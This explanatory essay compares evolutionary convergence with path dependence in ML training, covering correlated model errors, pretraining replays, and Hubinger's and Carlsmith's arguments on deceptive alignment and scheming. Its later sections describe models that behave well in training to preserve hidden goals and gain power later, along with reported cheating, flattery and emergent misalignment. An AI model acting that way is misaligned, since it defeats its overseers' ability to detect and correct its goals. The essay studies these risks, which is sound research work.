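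The number of times a trait evolved is therefore a poor measure of how inevitable it was. Distance on the family tree is a better guide to whether lineages evolved the trait independently, but distant relatives can still share old developmental genes. Genetic differences don't establish independence either. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* notes that similar traits can arise through different genetic mechanisms, and that a lineage's history may limit which of them it can use.

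Whether two outcomes count as the same also depends on how the trait is described. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, have converged on extracting grubs from wood, but the bird uses its beak and tongue while the lemur uses its teeth and a long finger. Similarly, two language models might refuse the same request for different internal reasons.

### Models from different developers

Models from different companies may not be separate lineages, because the companies use overlapping text and similar methods. If several of these models flatter their users, the shared text and methods may be the cause, so the pattern doesn't show that flattery is a likely result of any training.

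Shared mistakes are useful evidence here, since models can agree on a correct answer simply because it is correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The errors of each pair of models correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, so the models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons, but does not separate their effects.

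Correlated errors greatly reduce the number of independent observations. If *n* answers have errors of equal variance and each pair has correlation *r*, averaging them is only as useful as averaging this many independent answers:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.591 between different models. Thirty such answers therefore provide about as much information as 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.591), or 1.65, independent ones. An unlimited number would provide only as much as 1 ÷ 0.591, or 1.69. Errors in the answer key could produce the same pattern, but removing the suspicious items changed the models' average errors by only about 5 per cent. The correlation could still come from knowledge the models share from similar text, or from how the questions were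 constructed.

The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it can't give the effective number of models in a comparison of dispositions. But it does show how misleading a simple count can be, since ten flattering models from ten companies may provide much less evidence than ten independent training histories.

Choosing models from different companies does not ensure that they are independent, because a model's company, like a species' position on the family tree, is only a rough guide to independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors were more similar between models from the same provider or with the same architecture, but that more accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the analysis allowed for provider and architecture. The 2026 study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between pairs of models from the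 same family and other pairs.

Outsiders also don't know how many models were trained for each one released, because developers can discard or retrain a model that behaves badly before release. A trait shared by every released model might therefore be common in training, or only among models that pass similar checks.

### AI histories that researchers can't rerun

Researchers have repeated pretraining mainly with small models, such as those in PolyPythias and DataDecide, which have at most about a billion weights. Before those collections came out, a commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* recommended a Stanford set with five runs each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and 600 checkpoints per run.

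Twenty pretraining runs of a model with seven billion weights would take about 300,000 GPU-hours, based on the figure Chang and colleagues cite. The leading models need far more computing time, and their developers rarely publish the training data, logs or intermediate checkpoints. Without these, outside researchers could not replay the models' training even if they had enough computers.

Outsiders can sometimes fine-tune a finished model, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with GPT-4o when they repeated the insecure-code experiment. They could measure what happened after OpenAI's safety training but could not return to an earlier checkpoint to test whether different safety training would have made GPT-4o more resistant.

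Every fine-tuning replay takes its checkpoint's past as given. Suppose that 90 per cent of pretraining runs would lead to checkpoints where a disposition has a potentiation of 5 per cent, and the other 10 per cent to checkpoints where it has a potentiation of 95 per cent. Across the whole procedure, the probability of the disposition is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14

A team that happens to have one of the unusual checkpoints will see the disposition in nearly every replay. Fine-tuning from that checkpoint does almost always produce the disposition, but the team would be wrong to conclude that the disposition was likely from the start.

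Chang and colleagues' refusal profiles show that this can happen in practice. A researcher with only one pretrained parent would have thought the profile highly repeatable, but a new pretraining run changed it substantially. Powell and Mariscal make the same point about evolution, where a trait may be almost certain to evolve once complex cells exist, even if complex cells were very unlikely to arise.

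### High and low path dependence

Some researchers worry about path dependence because it could affect whether an AI system ends up with harmful goals. Hebbar and Hubinger describe two extremes in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. They call the parts of a network that work together on a task "circuits".

| | Maximum path dependence | Minimum path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Learn different circuits early and end up different | End up much the same |
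| Late training | Keeps the main properties of the early model | Often replaces early circuits and changes those properties |
| Tests halfway through | Predict the final model well | May miss what appears later |
| Early interventions | Can have lasting effects | Tend to wash out |
| Small differences between laboratories | May lead to different dispositions | Matter little |

High path dependence is useful because a developer could check a model's goals while it is still simple and expect the result to hold later. It is also dangerous, since another laboratory might copy the method with small changes and get a model with different goals.

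Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the properties in each column occur together, but say they have no proof. The experiments with language models suggest that the properties can occur separately. Feng and colleagues' 20 runs ended with very different rates of admitting failure, as the first column predicts. Yet replays from halfway through one of those runs also varied widely, so a test at that point would have been a poor predictor of the final rate.

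Path dependence can also differ between traits in the same models, as it did in McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT. It therefore makes more sense to ask how path dependent a particular trait is under a particular training method than whether machine learning as a whole is path dependent.

### The argument about deceptive alignment

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, applied the distinction to deceptive alignment in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training to preserve goals that its developers do not share. Hubinger compares it with two other kinds of model that would behave equally well.

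| Kind of model | Why it behaves well | What training has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Its own goals match what the developers want | Nearly perfect goals before the model understands its training |
| Corrigibly aligned | It aims to find out what the developers want and do it | A reliable way to identify what they want, refined over many steps |
| Deceptively aligned | It has other long-term goals and behaves well to avoid being changed | Long-term versions of the rough goals it already has |

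The argument assumes training so demanding that only a model that fully understands what the developers want can succeed. Under high path dependence, training is most likely to lead to an outcome it can reach by a short route with large gains along the way. Hubinger thinks deception has the shortest route. For example, a model that has learned to collect gold coins in each training task only has to start caring about gold coins in the long term. It can then work out that behaving well now will let it collect more coins later.

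Under low path dependence, training finds much the same solution by any route, so the outcome depends on the properties of the finished models. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, which makes it simpler to specify than a model that contains an exact description of what the developers want. It is also slower, because it has to do extra reasoning to work out why it should behave well. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more than speed and concludes that training favours deception under both high and low path dependence.

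The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Carlsmith uses "scheming" for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. The report criticizes the single label "path dependence" because it covers at least three separate questions:

- Would a new random starting point change the result?
- Would a slightly different training process change it?
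- Does the result depend on the fact that training must build the model step by step, instead of jumping straight to a finished one?

Different results across seeds do not show that the order of learning matters. Carlsmith describes work by Chris Mingard and collaborators suggesting that, in some settings, training behaves roughly like drawing random networks until one performs well. If so, and if 30 per cent of the networks that perform well follow a certain rule, about 30 per cent of training runs would end with that rule even if the order of learning had no influence. Identical results across seeds do not settle the question either, because step-by-step training could exclude the same alternatives every time. Evolution may also exclude alternatives in this way, which could be one reason animals have no wheels.

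Carlsmith treats effects of training order as evidence that the steps matter. The experiment that placed the same safety text first or last is a modest example. The order changed how much of their refusal behavior the models later lost.

The need for small steps also complicates the argument that deception has the shortest route. Gradient descent follows small changes that improve the score. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith questions whether such changes could turn short-term goals into long-term ones, because a slightly longer time horizon might bring no reward. Carlsmith does not consider this objection decisive, because networks have so many weights that a gradual route may exist where nobody expects one. People who argued that eyes could not evolve overlooked a gradual route in the same way.

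Carlsmith guesses that the path matters and that this makes scheming more likely. He expects the extra reasoning to count against schemers in a direct comparison of finished models, so he thinks the most likely way to get a schemer is for a suitable goal to arise early and then persist. Unlike Carlsmith, Hubinger expects deceptive models to win the direct comparison too.

Replays could test parts of this disagreement, such as whether goals that arise early usually survive later training. They could not easily measure how often deceptive alignment occurs, because a deceptively aligned model by definition behaves like an aligned one during training, so ordinary behavioural tests would not distinguish the two.

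### Agreement across seeds and robustness to intervention

In the comments on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, one commenter offered to bet that most current architectures have almost no path dependence, because researchers can usually replicate results. Another replied that nearly every random start could lead to the same result even if a simple change in training led to a different one.

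The reply gave the example of a small network that learns to separate two groups of points. Ordinary training produces one boundary between them. If training penalizes large weights for only the first 100 steps, the network learns a different boundary and keeps it for at least 5,000 more steps. Even if training from random starts produced that second boundary only once in 10¹⁵ runs, a developer could produce it reliably with 100 steps of a standard technique.

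The first commenter accepted that such a change was probably possible but would not call it path dependence, because the path makes almost no difference in the runs the procedure normally produces. The two commenters were using Beatty's two senses of contingency. Agreement across seeds shows that an outcome is predictable from a given starting point and procedure, but not whether it depends on a particular feature of that procedure, since every run has that feature.

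In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, seven of the models showed no significant misalignment with any seed after training on insecure code, but all seven became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice. Li and colleagues got a similar result by tripling the learning rate, which made cheating increase in every run instead of about half.

Outcomes can also vary between seeds without depending on a particular intervention. If 60 per cent of runs produce flattery both with and without a certain set of documents, the result of any one run is unpredictable, but removing the documents will not make flattery less likely.

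Running more seeds can't replace testing more interventions. If 100 runs with different seeds all produce a model that refuses dangerous requests, the chance that a new seed would produce one that doesn't is probably below 3 per cent. That figure does not apply when a customer fine-tunes the model on new data, because the customer has changed the procedure. Even harmless data can weaken refusals, as it did in Fraser and colleagues' experiments. Researchers who claim that a disposition is robust should therefore report which changes it has survived as well as how many seeds they ran.
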